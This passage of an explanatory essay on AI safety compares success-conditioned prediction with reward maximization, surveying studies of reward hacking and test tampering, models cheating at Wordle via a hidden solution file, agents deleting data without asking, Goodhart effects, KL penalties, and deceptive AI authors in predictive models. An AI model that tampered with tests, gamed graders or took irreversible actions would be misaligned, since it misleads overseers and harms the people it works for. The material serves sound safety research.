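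The proponent's example is a model that stores its last 10,000 runs and is conditioned on a reward in the top 5 percent. In one run, the model finds an exploit by chance and gets a far higher reward than in any other. The other 499 runs in the top 5 percent contain ordinary good play. A model that always used the exploit would predict those 499 runs very badly, so training should raise the exploit's probability only slightly.

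This argument is right about the next round, but the limit doesn't last much longer. Suppose the exploit always works, the model copies the proportions in the top 500 exactly, and each round replaces the memory with 10,000 new runs.

| Round | Runs that use the exploit | Share of the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 4% |
| 2 | 400 | 80% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 100% |

Aiming for the top 5 percent lets an action become up to 20 times as common each round, so the exploit goes from one run to every run in four rounds. The proponent suggests always drawing half of the data from the original human runs. This slows the growth to a factor of 10, but the exploit still fills the top 500 by the third round, because selecting by reward discards most of the human runs. Reserving half of the selected runs for human play would be more effective.

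In this example, people have a good chance to intervene between rounds, because anyone who inspected the highest scores would find the single run with an extraordinary reward. An exploit that gives only an ordinary high score would be much harder to spot.

The critic doubts that the model will treat the exploit as one run in 500. A large model learns how its environment works, so one example may be enough to change its plan, much as a mouse that finds a maze's food in a new place goes straight there the next time. The model might not even need the example, since it could read about the exploit. The critic adds that one enormous reward should change the model's estimate of what rewards are possible. If scores have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the top 5 percent begins at about 125. After a score of 10,000, a model that had to guess that threshold might guess far higher and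 abandon ordinary play at once.

The proponent replies that a program calculates the target from the stored runs, not from the model's guess. The proponent adds that an online decision transformer learns to act like past runs that earned the requested reward, not to do whatever makes that reward most likely. This answers the critic's argument about the target for the system the proponent describes, but the answer depends on the selection rule. If the operator requests the highest reward on record, only the exploit matches, and the change is immediate. The proponent accepts that exponential weights are also more dangerous. If the exploit scored just 10 points more than each of the other 9,999 runs, weighting each run by exp(reward) would give the exploit 69 percent of the total weight.

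The critic's argument is stronger for runs that go wrong. A model that has fallen behind but still has to reach the top 5 percent may use the exploit because nothing else will work, as in the bad state of the invented task. Suppose the exploit occurs once in 10,000 runs, and ordinary play from a poor position reaches the target just as rarely. Conditioning then gives the exploit a probability of about 50 percent, compared with 0.2 percent at the start of a run. This requires the model to predict that the exploit would still work from that position, which a capable model is more likely to do. The exploit therefore spreads gradually, as the proponent expects, only if the target is broad, the model accurately reproduces the proportions in its training data, and few runs fall far behind. The sudden switch that the critic expects requires either an extreme target or a model that generalizes well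 from very little evidence.

#### Evidence from trained models

No experiment tests the two predictions on the same system, but several recent ones bear on the assumptions. Roth and colleagues had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models could remember earlier games, and a hidden file contained the solution. Two never cheated. The others often needed several games to discover the file, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. This supports the critic, since the models were not retrained between games. Part of the effect may come from differences between models, because a model that cheats once is also likely to be one that cheats often.

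There is also evidence that a text can introduce an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four models learned about weaknesses in a testing environment from synthetic documents and later exploited them during reinforcement learning, although the prompt didn't mention these weaknesses. However, the behaviour emerged during training rather than at the first opportunity.

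Other experiments look more like Brun and Sun's rounds. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to combine numbers into a given total and let them edit the program that checked the answer. A stronger model supplied about 15,600 solutions that passed the check, but 1.2 percent had passed by tampering, so selecting for success could not remove them. Models trained on these solutions almost never tampered at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them later reached peak tampering rates of 80 to 90 percent. The same two had not learned to tamper when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Another model, Llama3.1-8B, stayed near zero even after training on the solutions.

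Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of tampering in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In one small model, shares of 5, 10 and 20 percent all led to a tampering rate of about 80 percent, and the share affected only how quickly the model reached it. This is what Brun and Sun's result would suggest. In two others, the 5 percent group levelled off below the other groups, at about 19 and 40 percent, so the starting share still mattered at the end of training.

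An exploit can also be too rare for training to reinforce. Brun and Sun's formula assumes exact averages, but any real training run draws a limited number of samples, even one with thousands of problems like *Countdown-Code*'s. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two cases in which a flawed grader rewarded an unusual habit, such as a polite closing tone, and the model did not learn the habit within the standard training time. Rarity is a plausible explanation, but the paper presents it as a conjecture.

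*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the largest study of timing, recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs in which small language models solved programming problems and could cheat the tests. It measured the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. One reason is that cheating on one problem made cheating on others more likely, which a formula for a single decision leaves out. Runs with more attempts per problem also tended to reach it sooner. If a model cheats in 1 attempt in 1,000, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a cheating attempt to reinforce, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2 percent chance.

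Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few runs that use less compute and predicts the median takeover time of a new training plan with an error of about 11 percent. Using it to order the problems nearly doubled the time before cheating became dominant. Cheating therefore spread gradually enough in these experiments to be forecast and delayed, but a low rate of cheating in the original model did not reliably mean that takeover was far off.

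## What happens when success is measured wrongly

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want. A company that wants working software may count a program as a success if it passes automated tests, but a system can also make a program pass by tampering with the tests. The tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in that a system can satisfy without achieving the goal.

Suppose that under the base policy 1 run in 100 passes honestly and 1 in 10,000 passes by tampering. A success-conditioned predictor imitates the runs that passed, and the share of fakes among them is

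0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) = 0.0099

or about 1 percent. The company then sets harder tasks, until an honest pass happens only once in a million runs. If tampering stays as easy as before, 99 percent of the passes are now fakes.

| Honest passes under the base policy | Largest increase the prior bound allows | Fakes among the runs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 times | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 909 times | 9.1% |
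| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 times | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,091 times | 90.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,901 times | 99.0% |

Tampering always passes in this example, so it reaches the limit set by the prior bound in every row.

An expected-return maximizer tampers in every run, on both the easy task and the hard one, if tampering passes 96 percent of the time and its best honest method passes 95 percent. If the honest method passes 97 percent of the time, the maximizer never tampers, while the success-conditioned predictor still tampers in 1 percent of runs on the easy task.

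Better tests can therefore help the maximizer more than the predictor. Suppose a new check catches nine fakes in ten. The maximizer returns to honest work because tampering now rarely passes. The predictor's share of fakes falls from 1 to 0.1 percent on the easy task, but only from 99 to 91 percent on the hard one. However, the maximizer's improvement lasts only until it finds a fake that the new check misses, and it will use that fake even if nobody in the data ever did.

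The 1 percent figure for the easy task also assumes that the predictor can reproduce an honest success. A language model can do this if its output is the whole program and the tests always give the same result. But suppose honest work passes only by luck, 1 percent of the time, no matter who does it. The predictor then tampers in 1 percent of its runs and passes honestly in about 1 percent of the rest, so about half of its passes are fake.

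### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

The quantilizer's guarantee against a bad proxy assumes that the trusted people cause little hidden loss themselves, at most k on average. Carey (2019) explains this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* by reasoning that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then respect it in the demonstrations.

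Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If no action has a hidden benefit above c, the guaranteed true average becomes

average explicit score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

The last term covers the benefits that selection may lose. It equals 9c when q is 10 percent, so even modest hidden benefits can outweigh the quantilizer's gain on the explicit score. One such benefit is an experienced programmer's habit of writing readable code, if the tests don't reward it.

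Carey also analyzes the opposite case, in which hidden losses can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit. A maximizer then guarantees the best explicit score minus c, and plain imitation guarantees the average explicit score minus k. No quantilizer can guarantee more than the better of these two. Quantilizing therefore has the best guarantee only when actions can be much worse than they look but not much better.

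### Carey's experiments

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximizing the proxy led to an exploit.

| Task | Proxy | True goal | Recorded human runs | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
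| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever |

Carey ranked the human runs by proxy score and trained small networks to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. Chen and colleagues later used the same procedure to imitate the best 10 percent of runs, so Carey's experiment tests success conditioning as much as quantilizing.

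The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on the true goal in all three tasks, but they mostly failed to beat plain imitation. On Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. In theory, Video Pinball was the most promising task, because it was the only one where the hidden part of the score could never be positive. Small samples may partly explain the weak results against imitation, since the best 1 percent of 380 runs is about four runs. These results support staying close to human behaviour when the proxy is bad, but they give little reason to select by that proxy at all.

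### When more selection stops helping

A proxy can also mislead through ordinary measurement error. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 10 points and the rest are worth nothing. A grader scores each answer at its true value plus a random error that doesn't depend on the answer, and a system keeps only answers that reach a required score.

The effect of raising that score depends on the tails of the error distribution, which determine how common very large errors are. In the table, the light-tailed errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The heavy-tailed errors are always at least 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

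| Required score | Excellent answers among those kept, light tails | The same, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 11 | 75% | 57% |
| 15 | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 100 | practically no answer scores this high | 0.14% |

With light tails, an error of 20 is far rarer than an error of 10, so a score of 20 almost always belongs to an excellent answer. With heavy tails, an error above 20 is still an eighth as common as one above 10, and because there are 999 worthless answers for every excellent one, a score above 20 usually belongs to a worthless answer. The heavy-tailed grader is more consistent on most answers, with a standard deviation of only 0.87, so a check on typical answers would make it look like the better grader.

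Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about conditioning on a high score. If the errors in the score are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

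There is a proof that heavy tails also undermine a KL penalty. In the example, the base policy produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. Neither policy gives excellent answers more often than the base policy does.

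Russo uses the χ² divergence to measure how far conditioning moves a policy. It is about 100,000 for the first of these policies and 100 million for the second. A limit on that divergence would exclude both, but success conditioning doesn't impose a fixed limit.

A KL penalty permits these policies, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case the true value may rise too. They also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from open reward models, the networks that score a language model's texts during training. When they scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. They then searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1 percent of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence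 of 13.35.

Light tails don't settle the matter, though, because an earlier experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in these models depend on the quality of the text. For example, suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader makes errors only on middling answers, those between −1 and 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, nearly all very high scores belong to middling answers. True value then approaches 1 instead of growing, even though every tail is light. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to pass, so they dominate.)

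### Strange behaviour in new situations

The prior bound compares a system with its base policy, which is only a model's estimate of how trusted people behave. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal estimate leaves a gap that a maximizer can use.

Training penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people did, but it does much less to stop the model from giving probability to things people would never do. Suppose the model gives a 1 percent probability to an action people never take. An agent can then take that action every time with a KL divergence from the model of log(100), or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

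The paper's main theorem concerns a Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced its data, with more weight on shorter programs. For each program that imitates the people, a slightly longer one imitates them until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the highest possible reward. Both fit the data equally well because the event hasn't occurred. If the change takes 30 extra bits of code, the longer program gets about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent can adopt the longer program's behaviour for a penalty of about 21 nats, incurred only once in its lifetime.

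More data helps very little. It rules out changes triggered by events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous data sets.

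A success-conditioned predictor can use the same model more safely if success is reasonably common. When 1 in 100 whole strategies succeeds, conditioning can raise a strategy's probability from one in a billion to at most one in ten million. A KL penalty offers less protection over many steps because rewards add up. With a penalty strength of 1 and up to 1 point of reward per step, the best policy can make a 30-step sequence about 10 trillion times as probable. But if success means a near-maximal reward that only strange strategies can reach, conditioning selects those strategies too.

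#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has this weakness by fine-tuning Mixtral, an open model, to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by another copy of Mixtral. The teacher earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. They built the network so that its total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

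The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, which tended to produce empty messages from the student. The program rated these as neutral, for half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their KL budget to establish this pattern, but continuing it used little more, because a predictive model assigns high probability to a simple pattern continuing. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward.

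GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agents' 88.7 percent of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 84.7 percent of the time. When conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though their average divergence per token was smaller. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long conversation remains normal.

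Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agents behaved less like people than their divergence from the model suggests. The test shows that a maximizer can push a predictive model towards simple behaviour that people rarely show, even with a fairly tight limit on divergence. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximizing reward. Cohen and colleagues did not test a model conditioned on positive replies.

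#### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed alternative is to use a pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if one model gives three actions probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 percent, and another gives them 60, 39 and 1 percent, the imitator uses 60, 30 and 0 percent. It asks a person for help in the remaining 10 percent of cases.

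If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator therefore also applies to divergence from the person. The same property would strengthen the prior bound, because the probability of harm after conditioning would be at most the person's own rate of harm divided by the success rate.

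Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. They hesitate to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might miss a plausible way for the person to behave. They also accept that avoiding inhuman behaviour may limit how far the system can surpass people.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a different kind of pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of good results, it avoids untested schemes because they might lead to that loss. Whenever its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent can eventually perform about as well as its best mentor, and that it won't be the first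 to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event. This makes a maximizer act more like an imitator where its knowledge is poor.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Best-of-n sampling selects outputs without retraining the model. It draws n answers from the base policy, scores them with a proxy and returns the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than n times as probable as it was under the base policy, so the method resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

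In the software example, a pass is simply a pass. If the program breaks ties at random, drawing more samples leaves fakes at about 1 percent of the passes it returns. The result is very different if fakes score even slightly higher than honest passes:

| Number of samples n | Returns an honest pass | Returns a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 62.8% | 1.0% |
| 460 | 94.6% | 4.5% |
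| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | over 99.9% |

Honest passes peak near 460 samples. Beyond that, extra samples mostly help the program find a fake that scores higher than the honest answers it already has. A pass-or-fail criterion avoids this because it scores an implausibly good result no higher than any other pass.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true scores, and small models trained on its preferences as proxies, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. In many cases quality rose and then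 fell. Where a proxy disagreed with the true score throughout, it was best not to use the proxy to select answers at all.

If quality has a single peak, a designer can look for it by measuring true quality on a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues did this and also tuned a softer version of the method, which picks randomly among the n answers but favours high scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers, the softer version gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards. Tuning it still requires some access to the true score.

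*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. With the right n, best-of-n sampling can be optimal if the base policy produces good answers often enough, but with a large n it provably exploits errors in the reward model. More accurate reward models delay this problem. *APLOT* (2025) reports that, with the paper's own reward model, true scores on two Qwen models kept rising over the whole range of selection tested. Even with a perfect scorer, stronger selection brings only modest gains. If true quality follows a bell curve, a bound in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) limits the gain from n samples to √(2 log n) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 100 samples and 4.3 for 10,000.

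Reinforcement learning has the same problem with proxies, and the available comparisons suggest that it is about as severe when both methods move the policy equally far. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case with five possible outputs, in which the proxy overrates two rare, poor ones. Best-of-n raises average true quality from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. The ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi considers. Best-of-n ends lower, but it also moves the policy further. At a KL divergence of 2.66, where reinforcement learning ends, best-of-n has a similar quality of about 0.41.

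When the proxy instead overrates a common, worthless output, both methods do harm from the start. Wahi concludes that neither is safer in general, because where the proxy errs matters as well as how far the method moves from the base policy.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the same two rules on pools of sampled answers. Under both, the true quality achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build it. These comparisons of the two rules use the ideal result of reinforcement learning, which real training only approximates, and the differences in practice may be larger. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier work in which best-of-n often won more often than KL-penalized reinforcement learning at the same divergence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that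 a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

The practical difference may lie mostly in how far each method can move from the base policy. The KL divergence of best-of-n from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 10 nats takes at least 60,000 samples per answer, and reaching 20 nats takes about 1.3 billion. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned their agents to use KL budgets of that size on two graphics processors. Conditioning by sampling is therefore more robust than reinforcement learning partly because strong selection takes too much compute. A decision transformer lacks this protection because requesting a one-in-a-billion score takes no more compute than requesting an ordinary one.

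## What this means for systems built on language models

A chess predictor learns from people who were all doing the same thing. A large language model learns from millions of authors with different skills and purposes, and it can continue a chess column as a grandmaster would or a ransom note as a kidnapper would. Many researchers therefore describe it as a simulator, a program that writes in the manner of whichever author best fits the text so far. On this view, the base policy is a mixture:

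π0(text) = sum over authors of P(author | prompt) × P(text | author)

Conditioning on success changes the weights of the authors by the same rule that applies to actions:

P(author | success) = P(author) × P(success | author) / P(success)

An honest expert gains weight if experts succeed more often than the average author. So does a fraud whose work passes for an expert's.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of how to use such a model safely. They list the simulator of human authors as one of several guesses about what happens inside a language model. Others are a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent with hidden goals. They work mainly with a broader version of the simulator, which predicts the world as well as the author, because what people write depends on what happens around them. They compare the training data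 to the view from a camera. An operator can specify what the camera shows, such as a document with a certain title, but not whether the document is good.

### Asking for an expert's document

The simplest way to use such a model is to ask for a document that a successful expert would write, and then read it. Gambles matter less here because each new word only extends the text, and the text's success doesn't depend on lucky events along the way. For example, if success means that a proof is valid, it depends only on what the text says.

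A prompt that describes the author by their results can still lead a model to imitate someone who was lucky. Suppose someone asks for the investment plan of a person who made a hundredfold return in a year. Careful investors almost never achieve this, so the likely author is someone who staked everything on one company and won. A request for a plan that experienced investors would judge sound doesn't have this problem.

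The contents of the base policy matter more. Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. The model wrote that no single solution exists, a fair prediction of what such an article would contain. They then presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The new label made a claim of success more likely, but the experiment can't show whether it also made the ideas better.

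Adding evidence to the prompt, such as later reviews from reliable sources, can help. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest labeling every training text with its true date and web address, so that an operator can ask for a real research article and is less likely to get a parody. But these are still only recorded observations, and a text can carry false endorsements as easily as a false title.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent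 wrong. A document in an expert's style can therefore contain false details that no expert would have written, and conditioning on the style does not remove them.

### When an AI is the likeliest author

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that asking a model for better work can change its prediction of who produced it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

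Adam Jermyn made a shorter version of the argument in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He imagines asking a model for the plans of a good and extremely capable biologist. Mild selection produces the work of an able living biologist, who may still invent something with harmful side effects. Stronger selection produces the work of a biologist so brilliant that they are unlikely to exist, or of an ordinary one doing the best work of their life. At some point, a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist becomes a more likely source of the text than any person.

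Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to an author being a deceptive AI that can meet any request. If people meet a certain request 1 time in 100, the probability that a successful text came from such an AI is 0.01 percent. That probability rises to 1 percent if people succeed 1 time in 10,000, to 50 percent if they succeed 1 time in a million, and to 99 percent if they succeed 1 time in 100 million.

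Jermyn adds that selecting by sampling is inefficient, since about 1/q samples give only log2(1/q) bits of selection and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. He concludes that training a bigger model for longer is probably a better use of the computing power. However, a prompt that asks for a one-in-a-million biologist takes no extra computing power.

The proponent of online generative modeling suggested asking for merely good work and letting repeated training gradually raise the standard. Jermyn agreed that this might avoid a sudden switch from human to AI authors, but he was not much reassured, because a gradual path could also lead from an average person to a dangerous AI.

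A language model could imitate a malign superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and hostile to them, even if its training data contains no text by one. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the model only has to assign some probability to such an AI having written some of the text. They add that the model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. They compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to write what such an AI would write, and nobody should follow that researcher's advice.

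As evidence that models do consider AI authors, they report that GPT-3.5 ended an essay on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the start of the essay instead, the model gave a person's name. They caution that OpenAI had already fine-tuned this model, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

The argument doesn't show that an AI author would be deceptive. Much of the AI-written text on the internet comes from ordinary assistants, and a strong document by such an assistant may be harmless. If only one in 1,000 of the AI authors able to meet a request were deceptive, a request that only AI authors could meet would produce a deceptive author once in 1,000 times. Hubinger and colleagues recognize that the danger depends on this proportion. They conclude that conditioning is safe but least needed if the AI systems the model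 expects to exist are mostly safe, and that conditioning on a very rare success is dangerous if those systems are mostly dangerous.

An extraordinary document may also have a more innocent explanation. The model may be predicting text from an imagined world where research is further along than in the real one, with better teams and earlier discoveries to build on. Hubinger and colleagues mention this possibility and think it could limit how strange the predictions become.

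#### Ways to keep the author human

Hubinger and colleagues consider eight remedies, and they find a weakness in each.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a computer can check | Leaves less room for manipulation | Few useful documents take this form |
| Describe a world with fewer AI systems | Makes AI authors less likely | An AI that already exists could fake the description |
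| Train on old texts and predict only the past | Goes back to a time before powerful AI | Less data and fewer useful requests |
| Describe a world in which developers build AI by safer methods | Makes an AI author more trustworthy | Someone must already know which methods are safer |
| Ask the model how to use it safely | Replaces a hard request with an easier one | The same doubt about the author applies to the answer |
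| Divide the task into separate requests | Makes each success less rare | One answer can't serve as the starting point for the next |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Teaches the model that its texts come from people | The filter may miss some, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Ask for less | Stays within what people could plausibly write | Gives up work beyond human ability |

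Describing a world with fewer AI systems may not rule out a deceptive AI, because such an AI could have faked the description. Suppose people meet a request once in 10,000 times, and the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the appearance of a deceptive AI that can meet it. The AI then accounts for 91 percent of the successes. An operator adds a news report that a disaster has destroyed the world's chip factories, which would prevent any new AI and to which the model assigns a 1 percent probability. The probability that the disaster happened and people still met the request is one in a million. If the model assigns the same probability to a deceptive AI already existing and having faked the news, the AI still accounts for 50 percent of the successes.

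Dividing the task works better in theory. Suppose humans would complete a project successfully once in a million attempts, but it has three independent parts that they would each complete once in 100. With the one-in-a-million AI author from before, a model asked for the whole project produces the AI's work half the time. If the operator requests the three parts separately, the chance that any of them is the AI's work is about 0.03 percent. However, the operator can't put the first answer into the second prompt, because a year's research that appears overnight is a sign of an unusual author. The risk also accumulates across requests. At 0.01 percent per request, an operator should expect about one deceptive text in every 10,000 requests, unless the uncertainty is about a fact that the model already knows and that affects every request alike.

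Hubinger and colleagues think a combination of such methods is the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from predictive models. They expect conditioning to fail for work beyond anything a human society could produce, because asking for such work guarantees that the predicted author is an AI.

### Plans that nobody has carried out

Some researchers think that if a request is ambitious enough, it hardly matters who or what writes the plan for achieving it. Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* that the danger lies in the plan itself. His example is a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a working human brain that runs faster than the original. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, weighted by length. If we know only that the plan would succeed, he expects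 that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

His reasoning has three steps. A plan that achieves something so difficult has to involve developing knowledge and technology that would also suffice for many dangerous things. Whatever its final goal, the plan is more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and removing threats. People depend on resources that the plan could use, and they might interfere with it. This reasoning doesn't assume that the plan's writer hates people, so it would apply to a success-conditioned predictor as well as to a maximizer.

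The natural reply is that a language model draws from the plans people would write, not from all possible plans, and people who want a faster computer rarely propose to kill everyone. Bensinger answers that a system able to invent brain emulation by imitating people would not be much like a person inside. He expects most programs that imitate people very well to be alien processes, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects to the idea of a random draw, arguing that training favours simple solutions that fit the data well, so the relevant draw is from those.

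Under the formula for π+, the dispute depends on how much rarer ruthless plans are than careful ones among human plans, and how much more often they succeed. Suppose people are a million times as likely to write a careful plan as a ruthless one. If both plans always succeed, the careful one remains a million times as likely after conditioning, even if success is extremely rare overall. If the careful plan instead succeeds once in a billion attempts and the ruthless one always does, the ruthless plan is 1,000 times as likely after conditioning. The reply to Bensinger therefore works if the first ratio is larger than the second. This is plausible for a hospital's building programme, because people have completed many of these by ordinary means. For a goal that no one has come near, there is no record from which to estimate either ratio.

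Bensinger's further point, about the model's internals, questions whether its outputs would occur in the same proportions as human outputs at all. The prior bound can't be used to settle this, because it starts from the network's actual base policy.

### Agents that act with tools

Operators also let language models run programs, send messages and change files. The model's own text still involves no luck, but the outcome now also depends on how people and other machines respond to it.

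Suppose an agent has to free space on a company's server by midnight. It can delete an old folder immediately or first ask the owner, who replies before the deadline 60 percent of the time. One folder in 20 contains the only copy of something important. A run counts as a success if the space is free by midnight and nothing important is missing. In the data, people asked first nine times out of ten.

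The agent deletes at once in 10 percent of runs and asks first in the rest. Deleting at once succeeds 95 percent of the time and asking succeeds 60 percent, so the overall success rate is 63.5 percent. Conditioning on success raises the share of runs in which the agent deletes at once to 15 percent, which raises permanent losses from 0.5 to 0.75 percent of runs.

An agent that maximizes the success rate always deletes immediately and causes a permanent loss in 5 percent of runs. An agent that maximizes average return never does so if a success adds 1 point and a permanent loss subtracts 100, because deleting immediately then averages about −4 points. As in the invented task with the bad state, the maximizer is safer than the success-conditioned agent only if its return counts the loss.

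Users are a source of luck in this example because the agent can't control whether they reply. Suppose the agent asks, gets no reply, and conditions on success again shortly before midnight. If people in that position deleted the folder even once in 1,000 times, the runs where they did are the only ones that succeeded, so the agent deletes it whenever the owner doesn't reply. This raises permanent losses to about 2.5 percent of runs. A tool that usually works has a similar effect when it returns an error.

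### Graders that reward guessing

Facts that the model doesn't know are also like random outcomes to it. The question "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" has one correct answer, but a model that never learned it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

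They argue that tests reward this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Some of these tests also use a language model to grade answers, and it may accept a confident wrong one.

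"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that maximizing the expected test score can lead a model to guess, but conditioning on success can do the same. Suppose a developer asks a model for the birthdays of 365,000 obscure people. Half the time it admits that it doesn't know, and otherwise it guesses a date. About 500 guesses are right. The developer keeps only those 500 answers, none of which is "I don't know", and trains the model to imitate them. The new model may have learned the right dates for those 500 people, but it has also learned to state a date with confidence when asked about another obscure person, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

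The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

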